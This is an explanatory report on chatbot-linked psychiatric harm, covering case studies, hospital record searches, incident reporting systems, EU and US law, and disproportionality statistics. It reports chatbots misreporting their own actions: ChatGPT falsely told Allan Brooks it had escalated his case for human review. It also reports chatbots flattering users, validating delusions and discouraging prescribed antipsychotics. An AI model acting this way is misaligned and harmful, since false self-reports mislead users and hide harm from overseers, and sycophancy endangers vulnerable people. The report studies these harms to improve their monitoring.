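A chatbot can also harm someone whose illness it did not cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to a London emergency department after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed his brain had been rewired and perfected. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness.

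The man gave his doctors a transcript of a conversation with GPT-4o that began after he took the drugs and continued into his time in the emergency department. The chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it told him that people with mania usually lose insight, and that his asking was a sign of strength. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he cited advice from a chatbot when he refused the medication. The refusal is easier to link to the chatbot than the psychosis is, because the transcript contains the advice and the doctors saw him refuse.

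After he was detained in hospital, he accepted olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks. During a second, voluntary admission, he stopped olanzapine against medical advice and still recovered, so the antipsychotic explains his recovery less fully than it explains Ms. A's. But he had also given up psychedelics and was sleeping again, so his recovery can't be attributed to stopping ChatGPT alone.

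Both adults became ill within days of their heavy chatbot use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a case closer to slow harm, in a 13-year-old girl. Her parents took her to hospital after a week of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot going back three months. The chatbot had assured her that someone she liked felt the same way, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later called it "a replacement friend" and recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to it.

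Other causes were present here too. The girl probably had a viral infection, was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and had a family history of mood disorder. About two months after she first came to hospital, she had a depressive episode and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which could explain the mania without a chatbot. The case adds three months of messages from before anyone sought help, which the doctors learned of only because her parents had looked at her phone.

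### Four roles for a chatbot

The label "AI psychosis" covers cases in which chatbots played different roles. Torous has proposed four such roles with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux. As a *catalyst*, the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. As an *amplifier*, it worsens symptoms in someone with such a history. As a *coauthor*, it helps develop a story that leads the user towards risky action. Torous's example is the British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had supported his plan. When the chatbot is an *object*, the delusion is about the chatbot itself, for instance when a user becomes convinced that it is conscious or has supernatural powers.

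The result of dechallenge, which means withdrawing the suspected cause, would likely depend on the role the chatbot played in the illness. In the Harvard University interview, Torous imagines someone in the early stages of schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. But if a stable patient loses sleep over a simulated romance and relapses, ending the romance might help.

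Torous thinks AI assistants very rarely act as a catalyst. He expected a wave of patients when the news stories began, but it never reached his clinic. He also says a true catalyst is hard to prove, especially from press accounts, which may leave out a family history of psychosis.

The number of "catalyst" cases depends heavily on how the category is defined. Torous requires that the person had no earlier *psychotic* illness, so Ms. A could qualify. The Vanderbilt researchers, whose study used the same four roles, reserved the category for "previously healthy individuals", which would exclude her because of her depression and anxiety.

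### The Danish record search

Case reports are poor evidence of how common a problem is, because doctors write up the patients who seem remarkable. A hospital system's records cover every patient. Researchers at Aarhus University searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. Petrova (2026) describes the search in *AI and mental health*. The records contained more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. A program searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that the researchers had asked ChatGPT to supply.

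The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. In the largest group, 11 patients, chatbot use may have worsened delusions. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved patients with eating disorders who used chatbots to fixate on calories. Fewer involved mania or the compulsive use of a chatbot to relieve obsessive thoughts.

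The threshold for "potentially harmful" was low. For example, the suicide and self-harm group included patients who had asked a chatbot about methods, though the chatbot may not have contributed to their wish to harm or kill themselves. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, believes that chatbots probably reinforce delusions by validating them, but Aarhus University's *New research* stresses that the study does not establish a causal link.

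The notes also record benefits. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, seeking something like talk therapy, or finding company when lonely. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. Comparing 38 with 52 can't show whether chatbots help more patients than they harm, and 38 out of 126 is not the risk of using one, because staff wrote down whatever came up and seemed relevant. They probably had more reason to note a chatbot that reinforced a delusion than one that helped with a shopping list.

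Chatbot use appears in the notes of 126 of nearly 54,000 patients, or about 1 in 430. If even a tenth of the patients had used a chatbot, the notes would have recorded it for only about 2% of those 5,400 people. Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, and he is probably right that many more went unrecorded. Their number remains unknown because harmful and harmless uses are not equally likely to be recorded.

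### The Vanderbilt record search

The second, narrower search covered a large American medical centre. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee began it after noticing more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

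The researchers started with 578,058 records from 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They searched the notes for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then discarded irrelevant matches and sorted the 73 remaining patients into three groups. The raters agreed in 86% of cases, and a third researcher decided the rest.

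| Group | Patients | Median age | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis": chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 27.5 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 29 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions involving AI, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 36.5 | 8 (29%) |

There were as many patients who had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use as there were patients with "AI psychosis". People with psychosis have long believed that radios and televisions were speaking to them, and Pierre and colleagues note that technological themes have become common in delusions. A chatbot's appearance in a delusion is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it.

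Within the AI psychosis group, the raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a coauthor in none. One case fitted none of the roles. The small number of catalysts is partly due to the strict definition, which requires the patient to have been previously healthy. Few could meet it, because 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication. It is still quite possible that a chatbot brought on a first psychosis in some patients who had previously had another condition, such as depression, but the notes aren't enough to tell. Coauthors are also hard to identify from brief notes, because that role depends on how a conversation developed.

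Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such people are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That is plausible, but it also means that emerging psychosis may lead people to use chatbots, as well as chatbot use leading to psychosis. The neutral group had a similar median age, so age doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

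How clinicians take notes might explain some of this difference, however. When someone arrives with a first psychosis, the clinician asks what has changed recently, and a new preoccupation with a chatbot is an obvious answer. A patient the clinic has known for years has many more appointments at which to mention ordinary chatbot use, such as asking for recipes. First episodes would then be more common in the AI psychosis group even if chatbots were equally risky for everyone.

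### Why the counts rose

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, or about one a month, compared with about one every four months before the release. Bergson and colleagues note that the timing coincides with documented sycophancy in GPT-4o, but they acknowledge that their study design cannot establish causation.

The coincidence in timing is loose. OpenAI released the sycophantic update almost a year after GPT-4o came out and withdrew it within days. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and a date after May 2024 does not show that a patient was using GPT-4o.

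Chatbot use was also rising, and more clinicians had heard that chatbots might be dangerous. Østergaard attributes part of the increase in the Danish notes to staff awareness. The University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* reports that Taylor, a psychiatrist, had not yet treated a patient whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered, but had begun asking patients with psychosis about their chatbot use.

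Suppose chatbots worsen psychosis in 100 of a hospital's patients every year. If clinicians ask 2% of these patients about chatbots, the records will show two cases a year. If they ask 9%, the records will show nine, an increase about the size of the one at Vanderbilt, even though the number of people harmed has not changed. One way to test this explanation is to check whether neutral mentions of chatbots rose just as fast.

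The Vanderbilt figures also help explain why Torous did not see a wave of cases. The centre treated more than 200,000 mental health patients over the period and had one case a month, so most of its clinicians would not have seen any.

### A rate of what?

Bergson and colleagues present 0.013% (28 of 215,712 patients) as the prevalence of AI psychosis. The 28 patients all had a psychotic disorder, but the 215,712 include everyone in mental health care, most of whom came for something else. If, hypothetically, 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among them would be about 0.26%, or 20 times as high.

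Neither version is a rate among chatbot users. The researchers couldn't calculate one because nobody had asked every patient whether they used chatbots. The figure also doesn't apply to the general public, because it leaves out people who never sought care and people who sought it elsewhere.

For these reasons, Bergson and colleagues' comparison with OpenAI's data is weak. They write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The 0.013% is close to the 0.01% only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. Bergson and colleagues counted patients over more than three years whose doctors linked a chatbot to their worsening, while OpenAI counted users and messages with possible symptoms, whatever the cause.

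### What records miss

A record search can find a case of harm only if the person is in care, someone mentions the chatbot, the clinician records it in words that the search covers, and a rater judges the use harmful. Cases of psychosis are comparatively likely to meet each condition, because psychosis often brings people to hospital, it has a diagnosis, and relatives can usually say when the behaviour changed.

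Searches of health records are poor at detecting emotional dependence. Suppose 1,000 people have chatbot-related psychosis and another 1,000 have become dependent on a chatbot. If 70% of the first group see a psychiatrist and 10% of those have the chatbot mentioned in their notes, a search will find 70 people. If only 5% of the second group see a psychiatrist, with the same chance of a mention, it will find five. These percentages are invented, but any difference in how often the two groups seek care will affect the counts in the same way.

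The Vanderbilt search could not have found dependence in patients without a psychotic disorder, because it excluded them. The Danish search could have, but the researchers counted companionship for lonely patients among the seemingly constructive uses. That may well be right for most of them, but emotional dependence might also begin this way, and a note from one appointment isn't enough to distinguish a lonely person who feels better from one who is giving up on other people. The 13-year-old's "replacement friend", for example, might have looked constructive in the first month.

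*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists other harms that may develop over time without any overtly unsafe message, including compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact. A clinician may record the poor sleep or isolation without learning that a chatbot was involved. The article also describes "spiritual awakening" experiences that can profoundly destabilise users but that nobody recognises as mental illness. Milder belief drift is even less likely to appear in a medical record, since a person who has slowly come to distrust a sibling has no reason to tell a doctor.

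*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that in some reported cases patients did not hide that they used a chatbot but concealed what they had shared with it. Chat logs could fill this gap for patients willing to provide them. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study of such logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

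Health records would also be more useful if clinicians asked better questions about AI use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* proposes that clinicians ask how and why a patient uses AI, how attached the patient is to it, whether it affects the patient's grip on reality or creates other risks, and how it affects daily life. If a clinic asked every patient these questions at every visit, its records would include people who use chatbots without problems and would show whether a patient's attachment was growing. But the number of recorded harms would jump in the month the clinic started asking, so anyone studying the trend would need to know that date.

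## Reporting systems for harm from chatbots

Health records cover only people who see a clinician. A reporting system can cover more people, because anyone who suspects that a product has harmed somebody can report it. No reporting system for chatbots is as broad as the ones drug regulators run, so reports of harm end up in volunteer databases, a support group's files, complaints to consumer regulators, and newspapers.

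### Where reports go now

The best-known collection of incident reports is the AI Incident Database, a public website that covers harms from all kinds of AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how the database and two similar projects work. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and the database publishes those that pass its filter. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that doesn't need submissions because it crawls the web for news stories about AI incidents and classifies them.

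Both methods suit harms that occur as distinct events. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, a witness can submit the story and a newspaper can print it. Someone who has gradually seen less of their friends over several months has no single incident to report. Wei and Heim also find that the databases often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, with little involvement from companies or governments. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter writes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (2026) that most people have never heard of these sites.

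The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, collects accounts of delusions linked to chatbots, often with the chat logs. Etienne Brisson founded it after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting off relatives. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the project had almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026. Brisson estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone looking for therapy. If that is roughly right, a system that monitored only mental health apps would miss most of these cases.

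People choose whether to send the project their stories, so its collection can't show who is most at risk. Most of the stories involve ChatGPT, which may only reflect ChatGPT's popularity. Because the project is known for its work on delusions, someone who has become dependent on a chatbot or lost a skill may not think to contact it.

Americans can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. WIRED obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025, and described them in *People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help* (2025). Most were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but a handful alleged delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so these complaints are far too few to be close to a full record of harm.

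### What the newspapers print

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) reviewed press coverage in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. They searched Google News for articles published since November 2022, screened the first 100 results for each query, and kept those in English or French that described a specific person's psychiatric crisis or decline in connection with a chatbot. Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, and these described 36 separate cases.

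All 71 articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, although the search went back almost three years further. Chatbots were widely used for most of that time, so the cluster probably reflects when journalists became interested, or how Google ranks old news, more than when the harm occurred.

Two coders read each article and recorded the type of outcome, which they could identify in 61 articles. The outcome was suicide in 35 articles, psychiatric hospitalisation in 12, a death other than suicide in three, a suicide attempt in two, self-harm in one, hospitalisation followed by suicide in one, and other harms in seven. The coders graded severity separately, because a stay in hospital can be more or less serious. They rated 40 outcomes as fatal, one as serious, 14 as moderate, five as minor or unclear, and one as unknown. Nineteen of the 21 outcomes involving minors were fatal,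 compared with 17 of 35 among adults.

These figures are counts of articles. The 61 articles cover only 36 cases, although the review's abstract calls each article a "case". A death that ten newspapers covered would appear ten times, so the proportion of people in the review who died could be quite different from 40 in 61.

The coders recorded what each article claimed about causation and did not judge whether it was true. Of 61 articles, 45 named the chatbot's behaviour as the main cause and eight named the company's decisions. Thirty-three articles said the chatbot had "allegedly" caused harm, 14 said it "contributed to" the harm, and five said it "caused" it. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned any alternative explanation, and 38 gave no information about the person's earlier mental health. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and police or medical documents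 in one. An investigator scoring these cases on the Naranjo scale would have to leave most questions blank.

Lawsuits seem to strongly influence which cases the press reports. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues suggest that litigation gives journalists identifiable people and documents to quote, and that it favours fatal or tragic cases. Few people would sue because their writing had got worse or they had drifted away from friends.

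A Guardian article from March 2026, which Stephen quotes, counted 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations among the Human Line Project's several hundred stories. By contrast, suicide is the subject of more than half the press articles with a known outcome. Neither proportion is an estimate of how often chatbot harm ends in death.

Some of the press cases may have been harms that developed slowly and became visible only at the end. In 23 articles the person had used the chatbot for months, while six gave a period of weeks or days. But 32 articles gave no duration, and 25 did not make clear how soon the crisis followed the use. Nine articles described the person as emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The coders recorded this under intensity of use, so dependence appears in the review as a circumstance of the crisis rather than as a harm.

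### Allan Brooks's complaint

Someone who recognises the harm and wants to report it can still fail to reach anyone. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined one such failure in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT user Allan Brooks gave Adler permission to read his transcripts, which run to more than a million words. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands.

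When Brooks realised that none of this was real, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Brooks asked whether that was true. ChatGPT assured him that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later, it wrote that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

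ChatGPT had made all of this up. It can't start a human review or check whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. OpenAI confirmed this to Adler by email.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described the psychological effect on him and offered the transcripts. After some exchanges with an automated screener, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. He wrote back that this was a report of psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. Support replied that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested that he give bad responses a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and again got no sign that anyone had considered the details.

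A drug company that received such a letter would have to treat it as an adverse event report. The letter named the product, described the harm and was far better documented than most reports about medicines. The thumbs-down button was a particularly poor substitute because it rates one reply, and Brooks was complaining about a month of them. If he had believed ChatGPT's first assurance, he would have had no reason to write to anyone. Adler mentions another distressed user, now dead, who thought he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through the chatbot.

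Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features and testing whether they describe those features honestly. He accepts that support teams receive an enormous number of messages and that many of their staff aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. This was a single complaint in 2025, so we can't tell from it how OpenAI handles complaints now. Brooks has since sued the company, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes him moderating meetings for people who have had similar episodes.

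### Designing a system that works

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) draws on 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security to set out what an adverse-event reporting system for AI would need. The system's designers have to decide which events are reportable, what a report must contain, who sends it and how soon, who can see it, and what penalties and protections apply.

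Gailmard and colleagues advise starting with a short list of severe events to report. A broad definition brings in many vague reports, and an agency with a small staff then has trouble finding the important ones. The agency can expand the list as it gains experience and keep it up to date through regular reviews.

Developers would have to report severe events, because they know the most about their systems and have the most to lose by disclosing problems. Everyone else could report anything voluntarily. American rules for medical devices already work this way. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

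Other industries have short reporting deadlines. Gailmard and colleagues cite a rule that gave developers of automated driving systems one day to submit data on an accident. Growing dependence on a chatbot, unlike a crash, has no specific time from which to count a deadline. For slow harm, it would make more sense for providers to regularly submit all the complaints they had received. Drug companies already file periodic safety reports of this kind alongside their urgent ones.

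The agency also has to decide whom to share the reports with. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its database of drug reports, so outside researchers can search it for patterns, including by disproportionality analysis. If each chatbot provider kept its complaints to itself, none could tell whether its users complained of dependence more often than other companies' users did.

Penalties and protections are harder to get right, because a company that reports harm may supply evidence to people suing it. One solution comes from aviation, where pilots and others can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs with the aviation regulator. In return, they get some protection from lawsuits and from penalties such as losing their licence. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a similar safe harbour for AI companies that report promptly and openly, as long as they haven't been wilfully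 negligent.

That protection would disadvantage people like Brooks, who want the company held responsible. Wei and Heim write that a system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but few do, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Fines discourage the candid reports that learning depends on. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be necessary, for example a confidential one for industry and another through which the public can prompt an investigation.

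Under the division between mandatory and voluntary reports, providers would have to report death and psychosis, but reporting of nearly all dependence, belief drift and loss of skill would be voluntary, and voluntary reporting is the least complete. A regulator could reduce this gap without lengthening the list of severe events by requiring providers to log and pass on every complaint of psychological harm, whatever they thought of its merits. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to record Brooks's emails.

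Even a well-run reporting system would provide only the number of reported harms, without the number of users needed to calculate a rate. Gailmard and colleagues list this among the system's limits and note that policymakers would need usage statistics to interpret the reports. The obvious source is providers, who could supply a count of users for each model version.

### What a report of slow harm needs to contain

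A report of slow harm has to describe a period of the user's life, so it can't be as brief as a report of a sudden event. The table lists the main fields, with entries from an invented report about a companion app.

| Field | Invented entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | Version 4 until 9 June, then version 5 | Shows whether the change in the user followed a change in the model |
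| Memory setting | On throughout | Shows whether earlier conversations could shape later ones |
| Hours per week | 2 in March, 6 in May, 15 in July | Measures exposure and shows when it rose |
| Start date | 3 March | Rules out harm that began earlier |
| Onset | Between mid-May and late June | Can be compared with the dates above |
| Outcome | Stopped seeing two close friends; distressed when the app is down | Allows analysts to group similar reports |
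| What happened on stopping | Saw friends again during two weeks without the app; withdrew after resuming | Serves as dechallenge and rechallenge |

The form should accept a range of dates for the onset, because people asked for a single day would guess. A range can still be informative. In the invented report, use had tripled by May, before or around the time the user began to withdraw, which is at least consistent with the app having contributed. If the user had withdrawn from friends in February, loneliness would more likely explain the heavy use. The form should also ask what else changed, since a bereavement, a new medicine or lost sleep could explain the same outcome.

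Few users could fill in the first three fields from memory, and many don't know which model they are using. With the user's permission, a report button inside the app could add the version history, memory setting and hours of use from their account, leaving the user to describe what happened. The provider would have to do some preparation for this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for advanced AI models, warns that information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and may be overwritten or lost by the time the provider hears about the incident. This problem is worse when the relevant period is a year.

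Analysts need a shared vocabulary for outcomes, or one will file "addicted", "too attached" and "can't stop" as three different problems. *Digital Adverse Events* offers a preliminary scheme that classifies each event by the kind of symptom, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. The scheme covers emotional dependence, social withdrawal and excessive trust in a chatbot's knowledge. As in drug safety, an event counts as adverse whether or not the product caused it.

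The European Commission has drafted a form for AI incidents, the *Reporting Template* (2025), though it was not designed for harm that emerges over months. On the form, a provider estimates how many users were affected, identifies who was operating the system "at the time of the incident" and explains the possible root causes. These questions fit a scanner that misreads an image better than a chatbot that someone has used every evening for months. However, the form also provides for an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, which would suit slow harm very well. A follow-up after three months could record whether a user who had stopped using the chatbot was getting better.

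### How much goes unreported

Even for drugs, which have trained reporters and established reporting forms, most adverse reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with the number of reactions found by other means. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

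If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions. That ratio varies too much to apply to every count. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so a single report could stand for anywhere from about six to 50 reactions.

Reporting can also be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. A bird strike happens at a known moment, often leaves a mark, and involves pilots, mechanics and airport staff who know where to report it.

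Slow harm from a chatbot is among the least likely to be reported. A user may not notice a change that takes months, and a user whose beliefs have drifted will usually think the new beliefs are correct. Other people rarely see the conversations. Because the harm has no date of onset, no single event prompts the user to report it, and by the time the harm is obvious, the user may see the chatbot as a comfort rather than a cause. The unreported share for slow harm is unknown, but it is probably no lower than the 94% for drugs.

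Investigators could estimate the share of cases that get reported using *capture-recapture*, which compares two separate lists of cases. Suppose a public register holds reports on 200 people in a city who have become dependent on a chatbot, and clinics in the same city independently identify 100. Ten people are on both lists, so the register includes 10% of the clinics' cases. If it also includes 10% of all cases, the city has about 2,000. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. In practice, severe cases are more likely to be on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. People who never notice a problem, and whose doctors never ask, are on neither list.

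Relatives and clinicians could report some of what users miss. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, call for a public register, like those for drugs, open to health professionals, consumers and family members. Some evidence suggests that a wider range of reporters helps. Wei and Heim describe an emergency department study in which staff reports were the most useful for identifying new incidents, but reports from patients and their families also revealed some.

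A relative may notice withdrawal or a strange new belief well before the user does, as Brisson did with his uncle. But people who lean on a chatbot because they are lonely may have no relative close enough to notice. Relatives also see the person's behaviour and not the conversations, so they may blame the chatbot for a depression that had another cause. They may also report a change of opinion only because they dislike it. Clinicians are better placed to judge symptoms, but only in people who become patients, and only if they ask about chatbots.

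Reports from relatives and clinicians would be most useful for detecting psychosis and severe dependence, because other people can see them. They would help little with detecting moderate belief drift or fading skills, which requires asking users the same questions at intervals.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union has the most developed rules. Under its AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to certain harms, including a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The Act gives separate reporting duties to two groups of providers.

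Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses such as medical devices and hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A general chatbot that people use for companionship or advice would not normally count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

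According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models. The category covers the most advanced models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Given this duty, Bockting and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that the Act leaves commercial chatbots unregulated. But a companion app built on a smaller model could fall outside both articles.

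Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the voluntary code of practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the code's reporting section. Companies that sign must look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and others a clear way to report them. Their reports to the authorities cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates are due every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The shortest deadlines are for other kinds of harm. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical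 infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

A psychosis that put a user in hospital could well meet the threshold of serious harm to health, especially since indirect harm counts. Emotional dependence would meet it only if it made the person seriously ill, and belief drift or loss of skill almost never would. Harm that builds up gradually may still qualify. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), seeks to align with the OECD's framework, and the OECD's definition of an incident allows for a series of events. Causation is the greater obstacle, because an incident counts only if it led to the harm, and in Ms. A's case the cause remained unclear even with full chat logs. Article 73 requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood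 of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.

The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage companies to report in doubtful cases. Unlike the aviation system, which gives pilots immunity from lawsuits, the code gives companies no such immunity.

California's SB 243, in force since the start of 2026, covers companion chatbots and, as Mills Rodrigo notes, requires reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. From July 2027, these annual reports will include how many times an operator referred users to crisis services. Someone who becomes suicidal after a year of growing isolation may add one to that number if the chatbot detects the danger, but the report will contain nothing about the preceding year. Someone who becomes isolated without expressing suicidal thoughts will not be counted. New York's law on AI companions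 has no similar reporting requirements.

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law limits this term to events such as injury resulting from the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. Gradual harm to a million people in separate conversations is not a single incident, so SB 53 would not require anyone to report it.

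Congress had passed no law on adverse-event reporting for AI when Gailmard and colleagues wrote in 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of that year recommended building up the capacity to respond to AI incidents, but Wei and Heim read it as mostly concerned with security.

China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, which Wei and Heim also describe, requires providers to give users a channel for reporting problems. Users could report a slow harm through it, but providers only have to report illegal content to the government, and a year of friendly replies would not usually contain any.

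Reiter notes that harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices must be reported to the government in Britain, but that no comparable requirement existed for chatbots as of April 2026. Britain therefore has no threshold at which harm that emerges over months of chatbot use must be reported, unless the chatbot is itself a medical device.

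## Disproportionality analysis of reports

Reports alone can't show how common a harm is, but they can show whether it makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Ed Napke, a Canadian drug safety expert, looked for such patterns by eye in the 1960s. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast episode *How to perform better disproportionality analyses*, he sorted colour-coded reports into a cabinet of pigeonholes and looked more closely wherever one colour stood out.

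*Disproportionality analysis* statistically compares the share of reports that describe a given harm across products. For chatbots, it would test whether emotional dependence accounts for a larger share of the reports about assistant A than of the reports about other assistants.

The comparison doesn't require the number of users, and it can remain accurate despite a lot of under-reporting. If A's users report only half as many of their problems as other people do, all of A's counts are halved, but each problem's share of A's reports stays the same. If people rarely report dependence on any assistant, dependence makes up a similarly reduced share of reports for every product. The method can mislead when something other than the product's effects changes the number of reports about one problem with one product.

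### Three measures from one table

An analyst first sorts every report into one of four cells. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Reports naming dependence | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | *a* = 40 | *b* = 360 | 400 |
| Other assistants | *c* = 60 | *d* = 1,540 | 1,600 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides dependence's share of A's reports by its share of the other assistants' reports:

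PRR = (*a*/(*a* + *b*)) / (*c*/(*c* + *d*)) = 10% / 3.75% = 2.67

The 95% interval around it is

exp(ln PRR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*))),

which here runs from about 1.8 to 3.9.

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc* = (40 × 1,540) / (360 × 60) = 2.85

The PRR and ROR are close whenever the event makes up a small share of the reports.

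The *information component* (IC) starts from the number of reports to expect if dependence took up the same share of every product's reports. With *N* reports in all, the expected number is *E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*N*. Dependence appears in 100 of the 2,000 reports, or 5%, so A's 400 reports should include 20 that name it. The IC compares this with the 40 that do:

IC = log₂((*a* + ½)/(*E* + ½)) = log₂(40.5/20.5) = 0.98

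An IC of 0 means that the count is exactly as expected, and each additional point means a doubling.

A result that passes a preset threshold is a *signal of disproportionate reporting*. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by pharmacologists, lists the usual thresholds. One rule requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic (a measure of departure from chance) of at least 4. Another requires the lower limit of the interval to be above 1 for the PRR or ROR, or above 0 for the IC. Assistant A passes all of these. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs and muscle breakdown, was stricter and also required more than 100 reports of the event for each drug.

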